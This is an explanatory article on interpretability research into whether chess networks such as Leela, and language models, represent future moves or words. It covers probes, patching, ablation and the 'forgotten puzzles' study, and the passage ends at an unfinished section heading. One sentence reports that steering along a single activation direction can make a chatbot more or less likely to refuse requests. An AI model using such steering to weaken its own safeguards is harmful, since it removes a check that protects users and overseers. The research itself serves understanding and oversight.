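# Decodable plans and look-ahead in chess networks, maze-solving agents and language models

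## What is a plan inside a neural network, and how is one looked for?

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. One strand asks whether a network that plays a game or writes text represents, in its internal numbers, what it will do several steps later. A representation of this kind that researchers can read out is a *decodable plan*. Researchers have reported decodable plans in a network that plays chess, in agents that solve mazes or push boxes, and in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because reading a plan before the system carries it out gives people a warning of what it will do and perhaps a clue to its ultimate goal. The goal is harder to work out, because one plan can serve many different goals.

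### Layers, positions and activations

A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions, arranged in *layers*. The first layer receives numbers that describe the input, each layer transforms its numbers and passes the result to the next, and the last layer's numbers are the output. The multipliers are the network's *weights*. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs score well, and then they stay fixed. The numbers that the network computes along the way for a particular input are its *activations*, which researchers mostly work with as lists, or vectors. Because the weights are the same for every chessboard and every sentence, a plan for a particular board or sentence has to be in the activations.

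The chess network and the language models are *transformers*, which keep a separate vector for each *position* in the input. In a language model, a position is a *token*, meaning a word or a fragment of one, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, where a position is one of the 64 squares and the output is a probability for every legal move. One can therefore ask what the network stores at the square h4, just as one can ask what a language model stores at a comma. The vector at a token can draw only on that token and the ones before it, while the vector at a chess square can draw on the whole board.

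The *residual stream* is the vector at one position as it passes through the layers. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it, so the stream at any layer is the original encoding of the token or square plus everything the layers so far have written there. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a channel that all the network's components share. *Attention heads* move information between positions. For each receiving position, a head computes how much to take from each position it can read, then copies in a mixture in those proportions. *MLP blocks* (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position on its own. So if the network stores a future move on the square where the piece will land, and that move affects the present one, the information has to travel between the two squares through attention.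 Researchers can cut that link and check whether the present move changes.

### Plans, look-ahead, search and goals

Suppose a woman leaves work at half past five to fetch medicine for her son. The pharmacy is across the river, and the bridge closes at six.

A *plan* is an internal representation of future actions or outputs that influences what the system does now. A driver with "over the bridge, then left at the church" in mind moves into the right-hand lane well before the river because of it. A route she remembers while driving somewhere else is not a plan, because it doesn't affect how she drives. *Look-ahead* means using the consequences of possible future moves to choose the present one. For example, she drives past a petrol station because she works out that if she stops, she will find the bridge closed. *Search* is look-ahead that compares several possible lines of action, as when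 she compares the bridge with the ring road and takes the quicker route. Jenner and colleagues claim that the chess network looks ahead along a single line of play, and they did not test for search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the network handles several lines.

Her *terminal goal*, the thing she pursues for its own sake, is her son's health. Getting the medicine is an *instrumental goal*, which she pursues because it helps her reach another goal. Crossing the bridge before six is a *short-horizon intention*, a commitment to a particular next step or nearby outcome, whatever further goal it serves. A passenger who could read her route from her mind could predict the next twenty minutes well without knowing why she was making the trip. A system that learns its goal from examples can also learn the wrong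 one. A delivery driver whose practice runs all ended at the pharmacy by the church may have learned to drive to the church. If so, he will still drive skilfully to the church after the pharmacy moves. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the one the trainers intended.

In chess, a *move* here means one turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move, so the third move is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. The *principal variation* is the best sequence of moves for both players from a given board. For language models, a *planning site* is the place in a text where the model forms a representation of a word it will write later. For example, a model may have to end a line of verse with a rhyme for "night". If it represents "light" at the line break, and this causes it to write "light" eight words later,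 that is *forward planning*. If the representation also influences the words in between, for example by leading the model to mention a lamp in the middle of the line, that is *backward planning*.

### Reading activations: probes and their controls

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a specific property, such as the tense of a sentence or the third move, from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on thousands of inputs, save the activations at one layer, label each example with the property, and train the probe on part of the data. The probe's accuracy on the rest shows how well it can predict the property from those activations.

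High probe accuracy shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes trained on the networks' sentence vectors could still tell past from present 78 to 83% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. That was within about two points of the score on networks trained on mixed tenses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that the network's later layers can use.

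Much of the information about tense had come in with the input. The networks started from pretrained word vectors, and when Ravichander and colleagues started them from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense for the simplest network fell from 84% to 60%. A probe score therefore means little on its own, so careful studies add a control.

One control checks how much a probe can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and trained probes to predict those labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A flexible probe, itself a small neural network, scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random ones, so it could evidently memorise even arbitrary labels. A linear probe, which computes only weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2%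 and 71.2%, so its success on the real task depends more on the activations than the flexible probe's does.

Another control is to apply the same probe to an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. An untrained network still passes along a scrambled version of the input, and a probe can find information in it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that detects the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights. When Jenner and colleagues ran this control, their chess probe's accuracy fell from 92% to 15%.

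The raw input is also an important control when probing for plans. The best third move follows from the board, which is in the input, so a powerful enough probe could in principle work out the move by itself. Likewise, a reader can often guess the next few words of a text from the words so far. Researchers therefore need to show that future moves or words are easier to decode from the network's activations than from the input. A probe that passes these controls shows that the network has computed something about the future, but not that the network uses it.

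### Changing activations: ablation, patching and steering

To test whether a network uses a property that a probe can read, researchers have to intervene in the network. *Ablation* means setting a component to zero, or otherwise removing it, to see what it contributes. Barez and colleagues describe a version called amnesic probing, which uses a probe to choose what to remove. If *h* is the activation vector and *w* is the direction in which the probe reads the property, researchers replace *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*, which deletes the part of the vector along *w* and leaves the rest unchanged. They then let the network continue its computation. If its performance drops, the property probably mattered, though the deletion may also have removed other information.

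Ablation can mislead whether or not it damages the model's performance. A component usually carries several pieces of information at once, so damage doesn't show which one mattered. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a language model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation that carried any of these does damage. If ablation does no damage, the component may still matter, because other components may take over from it. The paper cites work in which such backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

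*Activation patching* is more targeted. The researcher picks two inputs that differ in one respect, runs the network on the first and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and replaces one activation with the saved value. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents these methods to non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If replacing an activation in the Colosseum run shifts the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Both prompts are in English, so the language of the prompt cannot explain the shift. In chess, the two inputs might be boards that differ by a single pawn.

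Copying an activation from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from a corrupted run into a normal one tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If component C works only when A and B are both right, restoring A alone in a corrupted run achieves nothing, because B is still wrong, yet corrupting A alone in a normal run breaks C. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone repairs C, and corrupting A alone does not break it. Patching also provides no evidence about inputs outside the chosen set, and according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the way researchers corrupt the input and measure the effect can change the interpretation.

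*Steering* means adding to or overwriting activations to change a network's behaviour. A common method is to average the activations over inputs that produce some behaviour, subtract the average over inputs that do not, and add a multiple of the difference during a new run. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers found in this way a single direction that can make a chatbot more or less likely to refuse requests.

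Steering tests a plan by rewriting it and checking whether the network carries out the new version. If the plan is real, changing an agent's stored destination should make it walk to the new place, and changing a language model's stored rhyme should make it compose a sensible line that ends on the new word. A successful rewrite is generally the strongest evidence of a plan, because almost any damage will make a network perform worse but will hardly ever make it carry out a different plan well. However, Barez and colleagues warn that steering may affect several features at once or work through pathways that do not correspond to a clean mechanism, so by itself it is evidence of causal influence and not an explanation. For example, strong enough steering to the left will send an agent left whether or not it had any plan to go right. Steering is most convincing where a probe has already found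 the plan in the same activations and patching has shown that their ordinary values matter.

### Measuring an effect in log odds

Many of these experiments report how far an intervention lowers the probability *p* of a chosen output, such as the best chess move. The usual unit is the *log odds*:

log odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At *p* = 50% the fraction is 1 and the log odds are 0. A drop of 1.5 takes them to −1.5, and solving for *p* gives 1 / (1 + e^1.5) = 1 / 5.48, or about 18%. The same drop lowers 90% to about 67% and 99% to about 96%, so the change in percentage points depends on the starting probability.

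This inconvenience is worth accepting because components add their contributions to the residual stream, and these sums feed almost directly into the *logits*, the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. On a logarithmic measure, its effect is about the same in both cases, unless the probability is already close to 100%.

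### The rival explanation

Anyone who claims to have found a plan in a network has to rule out the possibility that the network has only learned many shortcuts, or *heuristics*, which respond to the present input alone and produce behaviour that looks planned. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A fork is often a good move, and a network can learn to play it from the arrangement of the pieces without representing any later move. They also cite evidence that networks with a residual stream tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, as a network relying on many heuristics would.

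Even with good controls, a probe cannot show whether a network uses a later move to choose the present one. The board pattern that calls for a sacrifice now may also be one in which a rook usually lands on h4 two moves later. A network that recognises the pattern could then represent both moves, although the rook move plays no part in the choice of the sacrifice. Interventions give better evidence. If changing only the stored rook move changes the probability of the sacrifice, then the representation of the later move is helping to choose the present one, which is most of what "plan" means here. Jenner and colleagues made the test harder by using only puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of the network failed. They also altered the boards in ways that barely changed the weaker network's output, reasoning that such changes should mostly leave shallow shortcuts unaffected.

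In language models, a test for planning has to rule out simple word association. A poem about evening makes "light" more likely throughout, so a probe may find traces of the word long before it appears, even if the model has not chosen it as a rhyme. A network may also combine look-ahead with shortcuts. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead on every board, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) investigates chess puzzles on which the look-ahead may run normally while learned preferences override it at the output.

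## Does a chess network represent the moves it will make later?

Chess suits this kind of test because an engine can work out the best line of play from a given board. Researchers can then look for the later moves of that line inside a network whose only input was the first board. Jenner and colleagues did this with the network of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

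### The network and its training

In normal play, Leela searches explicitly with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. The network guides the search with two outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability for every legal move, which determines the branches that the search tries first. The *value head* estimates who will win from each position that the search reaches. The search visits promising moves more often, and Leela plays the most visited move. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and used only the policy head. The network then computes its move in a single pass through its layers, so any look-ahead has to happen inside that pass.

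The training gives some reason to expect look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes how Leela plays games against itself with search, and how its policy head learns to match the share of visits that the search gave each move. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from games that an earlier network had played this way. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on the design of such networks, used games in which the search covered about 600 positions for each move. The network thus learns to predict in one pass what a search through hundreds of positions would conclude. Looking ahead would help it do this, but so would many shortcuts, and the training rewards accurate predictions however the network makes them.

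The network plays well even without search, though estimates of its strength differ. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot built on a slightly smaller Leela network that reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players and far above most amateurs. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that the network from the look-ahead study, playing on Lichess with some randomness in its opening moves, reached between about 2100 and 2300 depending on the time limit. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes recent networks that play without search as reaching up to human master strength.

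The network has 15 layers, 24 attention heads in each layer and about 109 million weights. It represents each square as a vector of 768 numbers. At the input, this vector encodes which piece stands on the square and which other squares some piece could reach from there in one move. At the output, a move's score depends only on the vectors for its *source square*, which the piece leaves, and its *target square*, where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that, in the middle layers, the network might also store its *future* moves in the vectors for their source or target squares.

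Leela normally receives the last eight boards of the game, but the planned experiments needed slightly altered boards, and it is hard to invent a believable history for those. The researchers therefore first trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same without any history. The adjusted network was as strong as the original.

### Puzzles that a weak network cannot solve

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. In each, only one move keeps the player's advantage, and the puzzle comes with its principal variation, which is at least three moves long. To remove easy puzzles, they used a weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 weights, and discarded every puzzle in which it gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's winning moves. They also discarded puzzles in which Leela gave less than 50% to any of these moves, because there is no reason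 to expect a network to represent a best line it has not found. Finally, they required the weaker network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line is forced and there is a single third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty.

The study uses one position as its example throughout. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. The capture opens the way for White's rook to move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate. Without the rook move, the knight move would only lose a knight. If the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move, its activations should contain some information about the rook on h4 while it is still choosing the first move.

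Activation patching needs a second board for comparison. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. Jenner and colleagues kept a candidate only if it brought Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% while lowering the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also rejected boards that became much better for the player, since Leela might favor the original move less there only because a stronger one had appeared. They then chose the remaining board that changed the weak network's output least. The combination no longer works on the resulting board. In the example, the altered square is h6.

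### Patching the square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues patched the activations for one square at one layer at a time from the run on the altered board into the run on the original board, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell.

In the example, the square with the largest effect changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it must be h6, because the two boards differ only there. In the late layers it is g6, where the knight lands, as expected, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square. But in the middle layers it is h4, where nothing happens until the third move.

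The same pattern holds on average over all the puzzles. At layer 10, overwriting the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle, which averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because the third move's target square was chosen in advance, while the other square was picked for having the largest effect.

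The square of the opponent's reply showed no comparable effect, even in puzzles where no other move lands on that square. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Hiding the best defence from the network may also leave its preference for the attacking move intact, since a player who overlooks the defence will like the attack just as much.

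Patching shows where the important information is, but not what it is. The differences between the two runs all start on h6 and have to reach g6, and h4 might only relay them. Showing that h4 represents a future rook move also requires evidence about what information moves from h4 to other squares and what the vector on h4 encodes.

### Heads that link the third move to the first

An attention head's pattern for one board is a 64-by-64 table with one number for each pair of squares. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn, head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 entries in its pattern was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the example, this entry connects h4 to g6.

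They then set that single entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. The drop is large for a single entry, since the network computes about 1.5 million attention entries for each board. The result also fits the patching experiment, where the third move's square mattered up to about layer 11 and the first move's square dominated after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. In most puzzles, though, the effect was smaller, so L12H12 cannot be the only route by which the third move could influence the first.

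A second group of heads seems to work in the other direction, from the third move to what would follow it. Many heads in Leela have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of one kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspection, and suspected that the network uses them to compute what a piece would do after reaching its future square. For example, if a rook would move to h4, a rook head could pass on which squares it would attack from there.

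To test this, they took the heads that match the piece making the third move and set to zero every entry that carries information out of that move's target square. They kept only the entry leading to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. Log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Doing the same in heads for other kinds of piece, or on a random square, had little effect, so the drop probably didn't come from general damage to the network. The experiment used only puzzles whose main line continues past the third move, because a line that ends there in checkmate has no later consequences to compute. The knight sacrifice on g6 illustrates the idea but was excluded for this reason.

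### A probe that reads the third move

To find out what the vector on the third move's square encodes, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe whose form copies the way L12H12 computes its attention. Let *h*(*y*) be the vector of square *y* at some layer, and let *t* be the target square of the first move, which the network's own output provides. The probe gives each of the 64 squares a score:

score(*y*) = (*U* *h*(*y*)) · (*V* *h*(*t*)) + *c*

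*U* and *V* are learned matrices that shrink each vector from 768 numbers to 32, the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries, and *c* is a learned constant. The probability that the third move lands on *y* is then

Pr(*y*) = e^score(*y*) / (sum of e^score(*z*) over all 64 squares *z*)

The score is high when the vector of square *y* and the vector of the first move's square match a pattern the probe has learned. The probe is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each vector separately, and it scores each square from these two vectors alone. A second bilinear probe then uses the predicted target square to predict the source square, which would be d4 in the example.

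Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The probe reached 15% on an untrained copy of the network, well above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares, presumably because the position of the pieces already rules out most squares. The rise through the layers matters as much as the gap between the trained and untrained networks, because a probe that solved the puzzles by itself would do about as well on the first layers, where the whole board is also present. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the analysis with the same network and filters, which this time left 23,601 puzzles, and reached 90%.

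The probe shows that the third move can be decoded from the activations, while patching and the single-entry ablation show that the same squares, and the link between them, affect the choice of the first move. The patching result alone could have come from unrelated information on h4, but it is hard to think of any that would also make the rook move decodable and pass through the rook heads. Together, the experiments make a good case that the network represents the rook move and chooses the knight move partly because of it.

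### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

The evidence holds for an unusual set of puzzles, filtered to include only ones that Leela solves. The 92% is therefore a probe's accuracy at finding the third move when the network has found the winning line, not how often the network finds one. The experiments look only for the moves of the best line, so they would not detect Leela following a losing line several moves deep. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* extended the evidence a little by finding the same signs of look-ahead in puzzles that the network solves partway through its layers but gets wrong in its final answer.

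The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, which happens when the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. Sacrifices probably pass the filter so often because the weak network rejects moves that lose a piece. The results are generally much stronger for these puzzles.

For most of the experiments the difference is one of degree, but the head L12H12 is an exception. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing its one special entry did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095, the reverse of the main finding. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have another function in these puzzles. The link from the third move back to the first, the study's most striking result, therefore applies mainly to sacrifices and exchanges.

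### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz examined this dependence on puzzle type and asked how far ahead the network looks. He labelled each puzzle by the squares on which successive moves land, numbering the squares in order of first use. The knight sacrifice is a 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In a 123, all three moves land on different squares. Five-move lines include sets such as 11223, where the player sacrifices a piece, moves another to a second square, loses it too, and then moves to a third square.

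Patching the square of the fifth move lowered the log odds of the first move in most sets of five-move puzzles. The effect was strong for 11223 and barely visible for 11233. Cruz found that the size of the effect depends mostly on the last three moves, whether they are moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5. In the table, A, B and C are different squares, and C is the one he patched.

| Last three landing squares | What happens on the board | Effect of patching C |
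|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece the player has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The opponent moves a piece, and the player captures it where it lands | Weak |

The seventh move fits this ordering only loosely. Patching its square had a small effect that Cruz calls non-negligible, and a probe for it did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one. He concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes also recovered the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. The network therefore contains information about the opponent's moves, but that information either influences its choice less directly or goes unused.

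Cruz's results suggest that L12H12 is one of several specialised heads. Among the three-move puzzles, it matters most for set 112, especially when the line ends in checkmate. Two heads in layer 11 matter more than L12H12 for set 111, and no single head stands out in sets 122 and 123. In longer puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. L12H17 does something similar, mainly in lines without a mate.

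The same mechanism serves moves 1 to 3 and moves 3 to 5, which Cruz takes as a sign that the network has learned something general. A sophisticated pattern matcher would also have a mechanism that responds to "piece lands, piece captured, next piece moves" wherever it occurs, and Cruz says that his experiments cannot decide between planning and this kind of pattern matching. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a learned pattern could be how the consequences of a future move help determine the present one. Pattern matching would be a real alternative to planning if the network represented later moves but they had no influence on the present one, and the interventions on the third and fifth moves count against that.

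### Does the network compare several lines?

Jenner and colleagues had left open the question of search. To investigate it, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move had to lead to a reply and a third move that the network predicted with high confidence. The two first moves and two third moves had to land on four different squares, and he excluded checkmates. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, some 600 met all the conditions.

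When Cruz patched the landing square of the first move in one line, B, the odds of playing the other line, A, rose, and the reverse also held. We would expect this of any network choosing between two moves. Patching the square of B's third move also often raised the odds of A's first move. This result is more informative because it shows that the later course of one line affects whether the network plays the other. L12H12 appeared to carry information from the third move to the first within each line, without mixing the two. The effects are small, and the plotted groups contain between 36 and 111 puzzles.

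This is evidence that the network represents more than one continuation at a time. Whether it compares them is harder to say, because the policy head turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so anything that lowers line B's score raises line A's probability. A network that assessed each line separately until that last step would give the same result. It would still choose between lines based on their consequences, which satisfies a loose definition of search, but it might not extend promising lines and drop the others, as a search program does.

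### Separate pathways for separate moves

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network with 15 layers and 32 heads per layer, without choosing a square or a head in advance. Each number in the network's activations helps represent many things, so they trained replacements for its attention and MLP blocks that describe each block's output as a sum of *features*, at most 30 of which can be active on a square at once. Many features had a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here" or "an enemy rook defends this square along the rank". Three chess players rated the features' consistency from 1 to 5. Features from the two kinds of replacement scored 4.15 and 3.73, and ordinary neurons scored 2.05.

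For a given board and move, Lin and colleagues removed active features one at a time and measured the effect on the move's probability. They kept the most influential features and connected two wherever removing the earlier one substantially changed the later one. They call the resulting network a *reasoning pathway*. They then compared the pathways of the network's two highest-rated moves, using the 100 most influential features for each. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their combined features, compared with 0.17% for features chosen at random. The overlap was 1.63% when the network rated one move much higher and 8.39% when it rated the two about equally. Removing a feature also had much more effect on later features in its own pathway than on those in the other pathway (67.1% against 1.8% when the network rated one move much higher).

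Lin and colleagues call this *parallel reasoning* across candidate moves. The low overlap fits this description, since the network evidently computes its support for different moves along largely separate routes. This agrees with Cruz's two-line puzzles, in which L12H12 served each line separately. Lin and colleagues recognise that part of the separation follows from the design, because the policy head reads each move from its own pair of squares. The overlap rose to 13.7% when the two moves started from the same square. A network that relied entirely on shortcuts could also have separate routes for separate moves, so low overlap alone is not evidence of look-ahead.

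Better evidence comes from one of their individual cases, a mate in two that begins with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and ends with a rook on h4. In the pathway for the knight move, features for a rook attack are active on h4 while another feature represents that the enemy pawn on h7 defends g6. Later features carry the information about the rook from h4 to g6. This agrees with what Jenner and colleagues found by patching and ablation, and it comes from a different network and a method in which nobody chose those squares in advance. However, this is a single position, and in some layers the replacement blocks account for little more than 60% of the variation in the original blocks' output.

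Another of their cases shows how far BT4 is from reliable search. White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature for "defended by an enemy rook" from the neighbouring square g7 onto h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%, so the network's output does depend on whether Black could recapture. But when they removed White's pawn from g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability rose to 91.7%. A procedure that examined the position after the queen move would find checkmate with or without that pawn. Here, information about defence competed with the result of looking one move ahead.

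Without search, BT4 solved 99.6% of Lichess mate-in-one puzzles, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% of mates in three, 77.6% of mates in four and 70.7% of mates in five. Counting both players' moves, a mate in five ends on the ninth move, beyond the seventh, where Cruz placed the limit for the older network. This does not prove that BT4 looks nine moves ahead, since a player can find the first move of a long mating attack by recognising the type of attack. The decline with length is consistent with look-ahead that grows less reliable with distance, but longer mates are also harder to solve by recognition.

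### Deeper in the network is not further ahead in the game

Maia-3 is another chess network, trained to imitate human players. It takes a skill rating as an input, so the same weights can play like a beginner or an expert. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn at every rating from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most for a move lay later in the network, by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer for forks. Litman notes the resemblance to human players, who plan further ahead as they become more expert, but the shift may not show how far ahead the network looks.

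But depth in this study is a count of layers, and a network can use its later layers for many things besides considering later moves. If the shift reflected longer look-ahead, it should be larger for longer combinations. Litman subtracted the shift for the best other move on the same board from the shift for the puzzle solution, and found an extra shift of 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three. These differences are too small to tell apart. For sacrifices, where Leela's look-ahead is most visible, the extra shift was indistinguishable from zero. A higher skill setting makes the network use more specialised heads, such as those that follow the geometry of knight moves, but the study gives no evidence that it makes the network consider more moves.

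### The algorithm and the ordinary position

There is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in hard tactical positions. Several interventions give consistent results, the probe has a good control, and a second team has reproduced the main findings. How the network looks ahead is understood only in part. It stores information about future moves on their destination squares, uses piece-movement heads to work out some of the consequences, and uses a few heads in later layers to carry information about the outcome back to the present move. None of these studies explains in general how the network selects h4 from the rook's many possible destinations, or how it evaluates the final position as worth sacrificing a knight for. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* lists planning in agents that play the box-pushing game Sokoban among the learned algorithms that researchers have already identified,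 but there is no equally complete account of Leela. One obstacle is smolgen, a component peculiar to Leela that computes part of every attention pattern from the whole board. Researchers can see that g6 takes information from h4 in a particular puzzle, but it is hard to trace why.

How often the network looks ahead in ordinary play is also unknown. Jenner and colleagues point out that human players judge many positions without calculating. Their puzzles come from the sharpest moments of real games, and their filters kept only one in forty. The filters removed puzzles that a weak network could solve, but Leela may well look ahead in some of those too. Patching would have trouble showing this, because it depends on altered boards that change the best move without disturbing the shortcuts. In a quiet position, where several moves are about equally good and the opponent has many sensible replies,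 there is no single third move to patch or probe for.

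## Does the chess network always play the winning line it has found?

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so they did not test whether the network can represent a winning line and then play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek first posted in August 2025 and later extended, shows that it can. They repeated the look-ahead tests on the same network, using puzzles it gets wrong.

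### Reading a move out of every layer

The *logit lens* applies Leela's policy head to the vectors of an earlier layer instead of the last, which shows the move the network would play if its computation stopped there. Leela complicates this by rescaling the residual stream after every attention or MLP block. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the output of every later block to zero but kept its rescaling, then passed the vectors of all 64 squares to the unchanged policy head.

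The resulting moves are good enough to play chess with. In a tournament between the layers, numbered 0 to 14, layer 5 earned an Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) of 993, layer 11 earned 1117 and layer 13 earned 1670. The full network reached 2268. The kind of move preferred also changes from layer to layer. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the first layers favour captures, layers 9 and 10 favour a queen check that only loses the queen, and layer 12 favours a rook move. The last layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 88%.

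These readings are not decisions, because training never rewarded layer 12 for producing vectors that the policy head could interpret, and the later layers normally change them. A trained decoder might translate the early vectors better, but it would learn to reproduce the final output, so it would tend to hide any difference from that output. Sandmann and colleagues tested one debatable choice, whether to keep the constants that the later rescaling steps add, and found that it changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

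### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one that some intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong. In the paper's main example, Black can force checkmate in two moves by taking on f1 with the queen, but the network moves the queen to c8 instead.

| Layer | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
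| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The first row shows a weakness in the definition. Layer 0 already prefers the winning move, but it does so because it favors captures. It gives 98% of its probability to the four possible queen captures, three of which lose the queen or leave Black lost.

For the look-ahead tests, Sandmann and colleagues applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues but selected 8,648 puzzles that Leela forgets. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. The network can therefore continue the winning line in these puzzles but does not start it. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and its first move is a check in 76.9%. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead of the correct first move.

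### The look-ahead still runs

The look-ahead tests gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles. Patching the target square of the third move had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though the effect was somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, where the winning move starts with a higher probability. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten set, so part of the gap probably comes from the positions themselves.

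Removing the single attention entry in L12H12 that links the squares of the first and third moves lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In the example, it reduced the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was therefore still supporting the winning move in the final output, even though the network gave another move a higher probability.

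Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether look-ahead had put the right move on top in the first place. They took the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and layer 13 still preferred the solution. Cutting the same entry removed the solution from the top in 29.9% of them. In the rest, other heads may have carried the information, or the network may have relied partly on shortcuts.

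The final MLP block causes most of the reversals, since 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles are still solved after the last layer's attention heads.

### What the value head and the search would have chosen

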